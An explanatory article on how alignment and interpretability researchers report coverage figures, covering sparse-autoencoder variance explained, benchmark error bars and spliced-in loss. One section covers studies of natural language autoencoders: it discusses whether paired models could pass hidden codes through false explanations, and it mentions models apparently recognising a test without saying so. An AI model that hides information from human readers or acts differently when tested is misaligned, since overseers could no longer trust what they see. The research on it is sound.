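# Coverage metrics in alignment research: how much of a model's behavior the methods account for

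## What a coverage figure says, and the terms needed to read one

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of its work concerns language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write text or operate other software. Nobody writes out in advance what such a model will do, so researchers find out by testing it from outside or by studying the numbers inside it. Neither approach accounts for all of the model's behavior.

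Alignment researchers often report the share of a model's behavior, internals or risks that a method accounts for. Any such number is a *coverage figure*. It may be the share of a model's internal activity that a method can rebuild, the share of listed risks that a set of tests touches, or the share of known attack types that a team has tried. If a method covers 90%, the remaining 10% measures what researchers have left to worry about only if the percentage is a share of the thing they worry about.

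### The four parts of a coverage figure

Every coverage figure is a fraction, and four choices fix its value. A reader can ask about each of them:

1. What counts as covered?
2. What is the denominator, the whole that the figure is a fraction of?
3. How much does each case weigh?
4. What is the baseline, the score that a trivial method would get?

A hypothetical model has ten kinds of behavior. In a typical batch of 100,000 outputs, 55,000 answer factual questions, 35,000 edit text, and 9,999 belong to seven rarer kinds. The one remaining output belongs to a dangerous tenth kind, such as helping a user build a weapon. A researcher has a method that completely explains the two common kinds, which make up 90,000 of the outputs, but explains nothing about the other eight.

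| What the researcher counts | Covered | Whole | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, each counting once | 90,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
| Kinds of behavior, each counting once | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Dangerous outputs only | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Outputs, with the dangerous one counting as a million | 90,000 | 1,099,999 | 8% |
| Outputs that a fixed guess gets wrong | 35,000 | 45,000 | 78% |

All five figures describe the same method and the same model, and the arithmetic is correct in each. The million in the fourth row is a judgment about how bad a missed danger is, and somebody has to make it. The last row brings in a baseline. A rule that labeled every output "factual question" would be right 55,000 times without any insight into the model, so the method's own contribution is 35,000 of the 45,000 outputs that the rule gets wrong. In general:

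adjusted figure = (score − baseline) ÷ (best possible score − baseline)

Here that is (90 − 55) ÷ (100 − 55), or 78%.

A different method that explained only the dangerous kind of output would cover 0.001% of outputs, 10% of kinds and 100% of the danger. Weighting by frequency makes sense for predicting what the model ordinarily does, but it is close to the worst choice for someone worried about a rare catastrophe.

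Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, give a general formula for the weighted case:

coverage = total weight of the covered items ÷ total weight of all items

The items are acceptance criteria, which are statements of how a system should respond. An expert can check them one at a time. Experts weight each criterion by the consequences of failing it. In the worked example, a public health chatbot answers questions during a measles outbreak. One criterion requires it to ask for the user's vaccination status if it doesn't know it, and another requires it to decline questions about other diseases. Suppose these are the only two criteria, with invented weights of 5 for the first and 1 for the second. Testing only the first then gives 83% coverage, and testing only the second gives 17%. With equal weights, either test alone would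 give 50%.

The denominator in this scheme is the "operational envelope", the range of acceptable behavior that the evaluators declare before they start. Hollek and colleagues hold that two coverage figures are comparable only if they share an envelope, which seems right, since a narrow envelope makes high coverage easy to achieve. Many evaluators don't declare one. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 standardized safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found an explicit statement of the risks covered in only 72.

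Every coverage figure depends on weights, even when nobody chose them. Yu and colleagues point out that raw refusal rates (the share of harmful requests that a model declines) treat all harms as equally common. They propose multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. After the adjustment, the estimated exposure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate. The adjustment accounts only for frequency, not for how much harm each answer would do.

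The rule for what counts as covered can change a coverage figure just as much. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) compares a generated security model (a list of threats and risks to a piece of software) with a hidden reference list under three rules. The strict rule counts only items that the generated model covers fully, the weighted rule adds half credit for partial matches, and the relaxed rule gives partial matches full credit. With 20 items on the hidden list, 8 full matches and 12 partial ones, the three figures would be 40%, 70% and 100%. In the benchmark's own study, the generated model covered every item at least partially, so relaxed coverage was 100%, although the model did not always keep the hidden list's categories or level of detail.

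Baselines are the easiest part to miss, because the name of a figure seldom reveals them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) defines variance explained, a common measure of how well a method rebuilds a model's internal activity, so that a method scores zero if it returns the same average every time. A method can do much better than that and still be no better than some other simple alternative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, therefore advises researchers to specify their comparison methods before applying their own, and suggests random directions as one comparison.

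### Inside the model: tokens, activations and loss

The glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) defines a token as a discrete unit of text, such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Language models read and write in tokens. Each model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units arranged in successive layers. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. In the standard design, each layer adds its result to the list it receives, so an activation halfway through the network is a running total of the results so far. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that Korznikov and colleagues studied, has 26 layers, and each of these activations contains 2,304 numbers.

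Single units are hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues describe, one unit often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for *directions*, fixed patterns across the whole list of numbers, and hope that each direction stands for one concept. A direction that stands for one concept is called a *feature*.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that searches for such directions. It works in two steps:

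- The encoder takes an activation and computes a strength for every entry in a large dictionary of directions. Nearly all of the strengths come out as zero.
- The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by its strength and adds up the results. The sum is a reconstruction of the original activation.

Training typically reduces both the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original and a penalty on the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Some designs instead fix the number of entries that can be active. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 dictionary entries, 32 for every number in the activation, and tried settings with 80 to 320 active entries per token.

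*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies the technique to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and describes a small set of active dictionary entries that "explains" each activation. The quotation marks are in the original and are apt, because the entries only approximately rebuild the activation. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard for a feature, whose activity must predict the presence of a concept and also affect how the model expresses that concept. Until someone has checked both, a dictionary entry is only a candidate feature.

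*Cross-entropy loss* measures how well a model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The model's overall loss is the average over all positions, which for these three would be 1.80, and lower is better. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero. Each occurrence of a token counts equally, so common tokens affect the average more than rare ones. Researchers also use the loss to check an SAE, by running the model on the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse it predicts.

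### Outside the model: tests, threats and error bars

Other coverage figures come from tests of what a model does. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a *benchmark* as a standardized test on a fixed set of tasks. Fixed tasks let researchers compare models, but they also limit the test to what its designers thought to ask. In *red-teaming*, people or programs search for inputs or situations that make a model fail, and they can adjust their search as they learn what works.

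Both need a *threat model*, a stated account of which harms could arise, from whom or what, and by which steps. For example, "A novice uses the model to get past one particular obstacle in growing a pathogen" specifies an actor, a harm and a step, so an evaluator can check whether any test addresses that step. A list of threat models can serve as the denominator for a coverage figure. Without such a list, an evaluator can count the tests but has no total to divide by.

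Test scores also have sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent questions is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*, and a 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. A score of 90% has an interval from 85.4% to 94.6% on 164 questions, and from 89.2% to 90.8% on 5,000. The 95% means that if researchers drew many sets of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average for the pool.

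The formula fails when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, because answers within a group are not independent. On one reading test, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the naive one.

The denominator also matters for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. The two estimates can be nearly identical, but the uncertainty interval for the broader quantity is wider because it accounts for which questions happened to be in the test. Neither interval accounts for a badly chosen pool of questions. If the pool leaves out the dangerous behavior, adding more questions from it makes the estimate more precise but still doesn't measure that behavior.

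### Applied, answered and right

Even when all four parts of a percentage are properly specified, it can be unclear whether it is the share of cases researchers applied the method to, the share for which the method gave an answer, or the share for which that answer was right.

Suppose a team has 1,000 model outputs and a tool that judges whether each is harmful. The team runs the tool on 900 of them, and it returns a verdict on 720 and "unsure" on the other 180. Of the 720 verdicts, 612 are correct. The team could report that it ran the tool on 90% of the outputs, that the tool gave a verdict on 72%, or that it judged 61% correctly. It could also report that 85% of the verdicts were correct, which is true but leaves out the 280 outputs that received no verdict.

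Different fields use the word "coverage" for different claims, so a reader can't tell from the word alone which one is meant. Hollek and colleagues count a criterion as covered once an expert has recorded an outcome for it, even if that outcome is "cannot be determined", so their coverage is the share of criteria *applied*. In selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, coverage is the share of inputs *answered*. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) follows the standard practice of pairing this measure with risk, the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold for answering raises coverage and usually raises risk. Because either measure is easy to improve by worsening the other, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) recommends the curve that relates the two as the complete profile of a system.

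Hollek and colleagues keep coverage and performance separate for a similar reason. A chatbot may pass every test it faces while most of the envelope goes untested, and a merged score would hide this. The evaluator who records a pass may also be mistaken, so the researchers' scheme requires evidence for every pass or fail, and an expert's judgment on whether that evidence was sufficient.

Showing that a method's answers are right requires known correct answers to compare them with. Researchers have none for the features inside a real model, as Korznikov and colleagues stress, so they use substitutes such as the quality of a reconstruction. When reading any percentage, it therefore helps to know what share of cases the researchers used the method on, what share it answered, and how anyone established that those answers were right. If nobody established that, the percentage is at most the share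 of cases answered, whatever its label.

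## Variance explained: how much of a model's internal activity is reconstructed

*Variance explained* measures how closely the reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) match the original activations. For each token, it uses two squared distances. The error is the squared distance from the activation to its reconstruction, and the spread is the squared distance from the activation to the average of all activations. Then

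variance explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average spread)

Variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse than that guess. One deliberately handicapped SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained averaged −0.017.

A score of 0.9 means that the average squared error is a tenth of the average squared spread. It does not mean that the SAE accounts for 90% of the tokens, the concepts the model uses, or the model's behavior.

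### Two formulas under one name

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out in an online note that researchers use the name for different calculations. The formula above divides one average by another. A rival version computes a ratio for each token first and then averages the ratios:

variance explained = 1 − average of (error ÷ spread)

Two tokens are enough to show the difference.

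| | Squared error | Squared spread | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| Token B | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Ratio of averages | 1 | 51 | 98% |
| Average of ratios | – | – | 74.5% |

Both versions average the same two token scores, 99% and 50%, but weight them differently. The average of ratios weights the tokens equally. The ratio of averages weights each token by its spread, so token A counts 50 times as much as token B. Neither weighting depends on how much a token matters to anyone studying the model.

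Heimersheim prefers the ratio of averages, which matches the standard statistical measure R². He could not think of a natural quantity that corresponds to the other version. SAELens and SAEBench, two software packages for training and testing SAEs, both used that other version when he wrote. When he compared his own figures with SAEBench's, the results made no sense, and a fellow researcher, Josh Engels, pointed out that the definitions differed. In the SAEs he plotted, the two versions were roughly proportional within a layer, but the ratio between them varied between layers. Either version can therefore rank SAEs at a single layer, but comparing figures from two papers is unsafe unless readers know which version each paper used.

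Both versions also compare a method with a constant guess, which almost any method can beat. Heimersheim tried K-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with the center of its group. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, 4,096 or 16,384 groups explained 72–87% of the variance by the ratio of averages. (The 72% figure was 80% in his first calculation, which he corrected mainly by changing the definition.) Basic SAEs explained about as much, though better ones often exceeded 90%. Clustering doesn't break activations into features, so a method can score in the 70s or 80s without doing so. Heimersheim called this a weekend experiment and didn't count it as evidence for or against SAEs.

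### High scores with the wrong features

An SAE is meant to find the features a model uses, and accurate reconstruction is only a sign that it may have done so. To test how reliable that sign is, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each a dictionary of 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones. These settings matched the true values, which researchers don't know for a real model, so the test favored the SAEs.

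The measure of success was *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For each true feature, the researchers found the most similar dictionary entry. They ran the test in two settings:

- In the constant setting, every feature was active in 1 activation out of 160.
- In the variable setting, frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 316,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare features in real models.

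In the variable setting, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK recovered 43%, about five times as many, but the reconstruction score did not reflect this difference.

Rare features are easy to miss because they contribute little variance. A feature that is active with probability *p* and strength *s* adds about *p* × *s*² to the total variance. At strength 1, a feature active on one token in 100 adds about 0.01, while one active on one token in 100,000 adds about 0.00001, so leaving out the rarer feature adds only a thousandth as much error. For the frequencies in the variable setting, the rarer half of the 3,200 features contributes only about 0.7% of the total variance, while the most frequent 9% contributes almost 60%. An SAE could miss the 1,600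 rarest features completely and still explain more than 99% of the variance if it reconstructed everything else.

Rarity can't fully explain the poor recovery, because the same three designs did even worse in the constant setting, where all features are equally common. They explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With that many directions in 100 dimensions, very different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations fairly well, and nothing in training favors the true one. TopK, however, recovered 99.9% of the features in this setting. It allows exactly 20 active entries for every activation, while BatchTopK only has to average 20 over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

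These results count against reading variance explained as an absolute level, but less against using it to compare otherwise similar SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark whose features are correlated, as real ones are. Feature recovery is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest dictionary entry.

| Design, with 20 active entries | Variance explained | Feature recovery |
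|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Ranking the designs by variance explained gave the right order here. But BatchTopK with 100 active entries explained 0.891 of the variance, nearly the same as TopK with 20, and its feature recovery was only 0.489. A higher score may mean better features when the number of active entries is the same, but adding active entries can also raise the score.

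Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, but researchers can check whether an SAE has features for concepts that clearly appear in the model's answers. Anthropic did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) with three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 entries active on an average token. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's entries were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so roughly 12 million of the 34 million were in use.

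The check shows that nobody could find a borough without its own feature by looking for one. It doesn't prove that the SAE lost the information, which may still be spread over several features. The same would hold for a rare dangerous concept, and the missing feature would barely lower variance explained.

### What the error contains

The unexplained share would be less worrying if it were unstructured noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether it is, using published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each token, they subtracted the reconstruction from the activation to get an error vector. They then fitted linear formulas to 150,000 activations to predict the error from the activation, and tested them on 97,000 others.

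The size of the error was very predictable. A weighted sum of the numbers in the activation accounted for 70–95% of the variation in squared error size, depending on the SAE and the layer, which the researchers summarize as over 90%. The full error vector, which includes the error's direction as well as its size, was harder to predict. Linear formulas accounted for 15–72% of its variation, which the researchers summarize as about half. Errors unrelated to the activation would have given a figure near zero.

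SAE reconstructions tend to be about 10% too small, which alone would make the errors somewhat predictable. Engels and colleagues ruled this out as the main cause of the predictability, because the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations. The SAEs seem to miss whole groups of directions.

Adding the predictable half of the error to the explained share would be a mistake, because predicting where a reconstruction will go wrong does not make the missing part any easier to understand. For a model with 2,304 numbers in each activation, the predictor of the error vector is a table of more than five million numbers, and no one has attached a concept to any of them.

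Larger SAEs make smaller errors, but mostly on the same tokens as smaller SAEs. Engels and colleagues found that multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a large SAE's errors well. An average of 90% variance explained can therefore include passages that every available SAE reconstructs badly, and training a larger one won't necessarily fix them.

At the middle layers, with the number of active entries held fixed, the unpredictable part of the error stayed roughly constant while dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. At other layers it shrank somewhat. The researchers trained new SAEs on the two parts separately. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. This suggests that the unpredictable part contains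 fewer undiscovered features of the kind SAEs can learn, so larger dictionaries alone may never remove it. Both parts of the error worsened the model's text predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

### Random directions as a baseline

The explained share also needs checking, because an SAE might have found the model's own features or only a set of directions that happens to be good for copying. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could not freely choose their directions. The handicapped SAEs had the same dictionary size and the same 500 million tokens of training text:

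- With a *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values, and the SAE could learn only when to use them.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the patterns that each entry responds to stayed random, and the SAE could learn only the thresholds and the dictionary directions.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

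If standard scores measured the discovery of real features, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much higher. The comparison used four scores: variance explained, interpretability, *sparse probing* and *causal editing*. For interpretability, one language model describes what activates an entry, and the test is whether a second model can use the description to pick out other passages that activate it. Sparse probing tests whether the single most relevant entry is enough to detect a concept such as positive sentiment, and guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing replaces, for example, parts of the activation for "Paris" with parts of the one for "Tokyo", and checks whether the model's answer changes for the country but not for the language spoken there.

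The paper's headline comparison puts the handicapped SAEs at 0.79 against 0.85 for variance explained, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures take the best handicapped SAE for each score, and it isn't the same one each time. The results for one design, BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, are more mixed:

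| | Ordinary | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" ordinary SAEs on all four scores, which is too strong for variance explained. Ordinary SAEs were significantly better on that score in all 30 comparisons across two models, compared with 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each figure is based on only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal.

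The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name implies. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each entry turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within exact reach of any entry is practically zero, so this SAE can contain rough copies of the features but not accurate ones. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduced variance explained from 0.785 to 0.691, but reduced the sparse probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637.

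The experiment shows that an SAE can score well without entries that closely match the model's features, so a good score doesn't prove that the SAE has found them. Ordinary SAEs may still have found them, and Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on SAEs. Handicapped versions of TopK also scored well on real activations, and from this they infer that TopK's success on artificial activations was an artifact of the simplified setup. But if these scores can't detect true features, similar scores for ordinary and handicapped TopK SAEs don't settle whether that inference is right.

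### How reliable the competing scores are

Variance explained has obvious limits, but the other scores may not be reliable replacements. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six tests in SAEBench and found problems with all of them, though some were much worse than others.

One check was to run each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so that any difference between the runs is noise from the test. For sparse probing with a single entry, two individual scores have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment is smaller than that. They averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the scores may be close partly because the test is too noisy to separate the SAEs. In one setting of Targeted Probe Perturbation, which removes the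 entries most tied to one category and measures the damage to others, two scores had to differ by 0.083, while the average score was only 0.094.

Chanin recommends abandoning both that test and Spurious Correlation Removal. In some settings, scores on both got worse as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, Chanin also built a perfect SAE directly from the true features, and it scored lower on Spurious Correlation Removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

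The most reliable alternative was a larger version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Even this did poorly at distinguishing SAEs of the same design. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each, and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven showed differences between variants that were clearly distinguishable from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. If someone ran one of the other tests only once, as is usual, the winner would therefore depend mostly on the random seed.

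Reconstruction error was steadier than every other measure and separated SAEs more clearly, so it is useful for detecting that one SAE differs from another. But Chanin points out that an arbitrary but repeatable calculation would also pass tests of steadiness and separation. Showing that a difference in reconstruction reflects better features requires evidence from outside the score, such as results on the artificial data, where the true features are known.

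### Whether the same features come back

Without a list of true features, researchers can at least check whether two SAEs find the same features. A dictionary entry that reflects something in the model should not depend too much on the details of training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps the same.

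They paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one so as to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. Under their loose rule, an entry has a counterpart if both pairings choose the same partner for it. The strict rule also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Design | Tokens | Counterpart (loose rule) | Shared feature (strict rule) |
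|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sizes. Ghosh and colleagues measured it by how well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstructions, rather than by variance explained, but the pattern fits what Korznikov and colleagues saw during training. Their SAEs learned to reconstruct activity early, while stable features formed later or not at all. After 5% of its training steps, one SAE had reached 0.80 variance explained, compared with a final 0.86, but most of its dictionary directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

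The loose rule is too permissive to support claims about individual features. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, it matches an entry for medical words such as "cancer" with an entry for mathematical expressions and code. Where similarity was high, the meanings did agree, as with two entries that both respond to comparative adjectives.

Even the strict figures are hard to interpret as a share of the true features. Two of the three example pairs occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random values. If they did, some of the agreement may come from those shared starting values. The highest achievable figure may also be well below 100%, since Chanin cites an earlier finding that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features.

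An SAE entry that doesn't reappear after retraining may still be meaningful. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which the unstable entries contributed little to reconstruction and formed reproducible groups. Different SAEs may divide the same region of activation space in different ways. But to claim that a particular entry *is* the model's concept of deception, for instance, a researcher would still need to show that the entry reappears after retraining, which a high reconstruction score does not establish.

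### Reconstruction through written explanations

A *natural language autoencoder* replaces the dictionary with text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes systems of this kind built for several of Anthropic's Claude models. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in under 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for close reconstructions and adjusts the reconstructor to make them closer.

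The researchers score the result by the ratio of averages. Before training the two models jointly, they trained each one separately using Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages. This alone typically gave a variance explained of 0.3–0.4, and joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8. These figures are not directly comparable with the SAE scores above, because the researchers first rescaled all activations to the same length.

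The explanations are ordinary sentences, so a reader can check some of them against the text the model was processing, and many are false. The verbalizer's explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the passage mentioned a source called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Its explanation for a rhyme about a rabbit quoted an earlier line that didn't exist. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while variance explained rose.

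The training objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The verbalizer and the reconstructor learn together, so any convention they share can improve the reconstruction. If the verbalizer always named a particular king when an activation concerned a certain dynasty, the reconstructor could learn to infer the dynasty from the king's name, and the reconstruction would improve even though the text was false. In some early runs without the preparatory stage, the output became garbled while variance explained went up.

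Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the explanations before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. It doesn't rule out one that depends on content, because a false name remains after translation. Removing contradictory claims lowered the score substantially. The researchers expected this because the rewrite deletes information, but it also means that some of the variance explained came through statements that can't all have been true.

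When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing those related to the passage had a larger effect than removing unrelated ones, as one would expect if a wrong detail can carry correct information about the topic. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

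A reconstruction score for text therefore shows that the explanation carries information about the activation in a form that this particular reconstructor can use. It doesn't show whether the sentences are true or whether a human would extract the same information from them. The explanations might have become more useful to the reconstructor without becoming more useful to people.

The researchers have evidence that this did not happen. They wrote five tests in which they could work out what an activation should contain, and checked whether the explanations revealed it. Performance improved over training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one classification test. Opus 4.6 had the lowest variance explained of the three throughout, yet its explanations did best on four of the five tests. The target models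 differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is a reason not to use variance explained to rank explanations across models.

Experiments on the model's behavior support the same conclusion. In the rabbit rhyme, explanations at the end of the first line suggested that Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to mention a mouse, reconstructed the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activity. About half the time, the model then ended the new line with a rhyme that fit the edit. In another case, explanations showed an early version of Opus 4.6 treating an English-speaking user as a Russian speaker before it replied in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with replies in the original language.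 The explanations have also revealed cases in which a model seemed to recognize a test without saying so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens. Their results support this advice, since broad claims were true more often than specific ones, and repeated claims more often than isolated ones. But they could measure this only for claims about the input text, which they could check against the text itself. They had no such reference for claims about what the model believes or intends, which is what alignment researchers most want to know.

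## Spliced-in loss: how well the model runs on the reconstruction

A reconstruction can be close to the original activation and still leave out something the model needs. The usual check, which *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out, takes three runs of the model over the same text:

1. Run the unmodified model and record its cross-entropy loss. This is the original loss.
2. Run the model up to one layer, replace the activations there with the SAE's reconstructions, and let the remaining layers finish. This gives the spliced-in loss.
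3. Do the same with zeros in place of the activations. This gives the ablated loss.

The three losses combine into one score:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced-in loss) ÷ (ablated loss − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2, the spliced-in loss is 3 and the ablated loss is 13. Loss recovered is then 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, even though the loss has risen by half. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives the true next token has fallen from about 14% to 5%.

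The spliced-in loss can reveal damage that variance explained misses. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on a layer of Qwen-2.5-7B where 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. An ordinary SAE explained 99.96% of the variance, but its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.115 nats. When they removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterwards, variance explained rose by about 0.01 percentage points, while the increase in loss fell by 44%, to 0.065 nats.

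### Choosing the ablation baseline

The 91% in the example depends heavily on the ablated loss of 13, which is worse than the 10.8 that comes from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. By this measure, uniform guessing would recover 20% of the loss. Replacing activations with zeros removes information and also gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

*Mean ablation* replaces each activation with an average activation instead, which is usually less disruptive. Other researchers leave out the ablated run altogether. The February 2026 post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* uses 2 − (spliced-in loss ÷ original loss), which is 1 if the loss doesn't change and 0 if it doubles. With an invented mean-ablated loss of 7, the same run gets three very different scores:

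| Method | Ablated loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 13 | 91% |
| Mean ablation | 7 | 80% |
| No ablated run | – | 50% |

Even "mean ablation" can refer to different baselines. Delisle and Tan replaced the part of each activation along the dominant direction with its average, either over all tokens or over tokens at the same position in the text. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average, but only to 4.44 with the position average. With these baselines, the SAE's 0.115-nat increase would give a loss recovered of 98% and 94%, respectively.

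For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using the overall average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61, while using the position average left it unchanged to three decimal places. This model's outlying values are mostly at the first token, so the average for that position restores them. The denominator of loss recovered is then about zero, which makes the score meaningless. These percentages are only illustrative, because Delisle and Tan ablated one direction rather than the whole activation and measured the SAE's damage on a different sample of text. But they show how much the score can depend on a detail that a paper might not mention.

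Arthur Conmy, a co-author of a paper on SAE design that used zero ablation, gave two reasons for the choice in an online discussion. It kept the results in line with Anthropic's earlier work, and it is easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires saying where the mean comes from. Another co-author preferred mean ablation but pointed out that the baseline hardly mattered for their purpose of comparing two kinds of SAE. This is right when the SAEs reconstruct the same activations in the same model. The ablated and original losses are then the same for both, so changing the baseline changes the percentages but not the ranking.

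It matters much more when the SAEs are in different parts of the model. Each layer contains an *attention* block, which moves information between tokens, and an *MLP* block, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the model's running total, called the *residual stream*. Conmy noted that replacing an attention output typically does the least damage, an MLP output more, and the residual stream the most. The ablated loss varies in the same way. If an SAE raises the loss by 0.1 nats where ablating an attention output would raise it by 0.2, loss recovered is 50%. In the residual stream, where ablation might raise the loss by 11 nats, the same 0.1 increase gives 99%.

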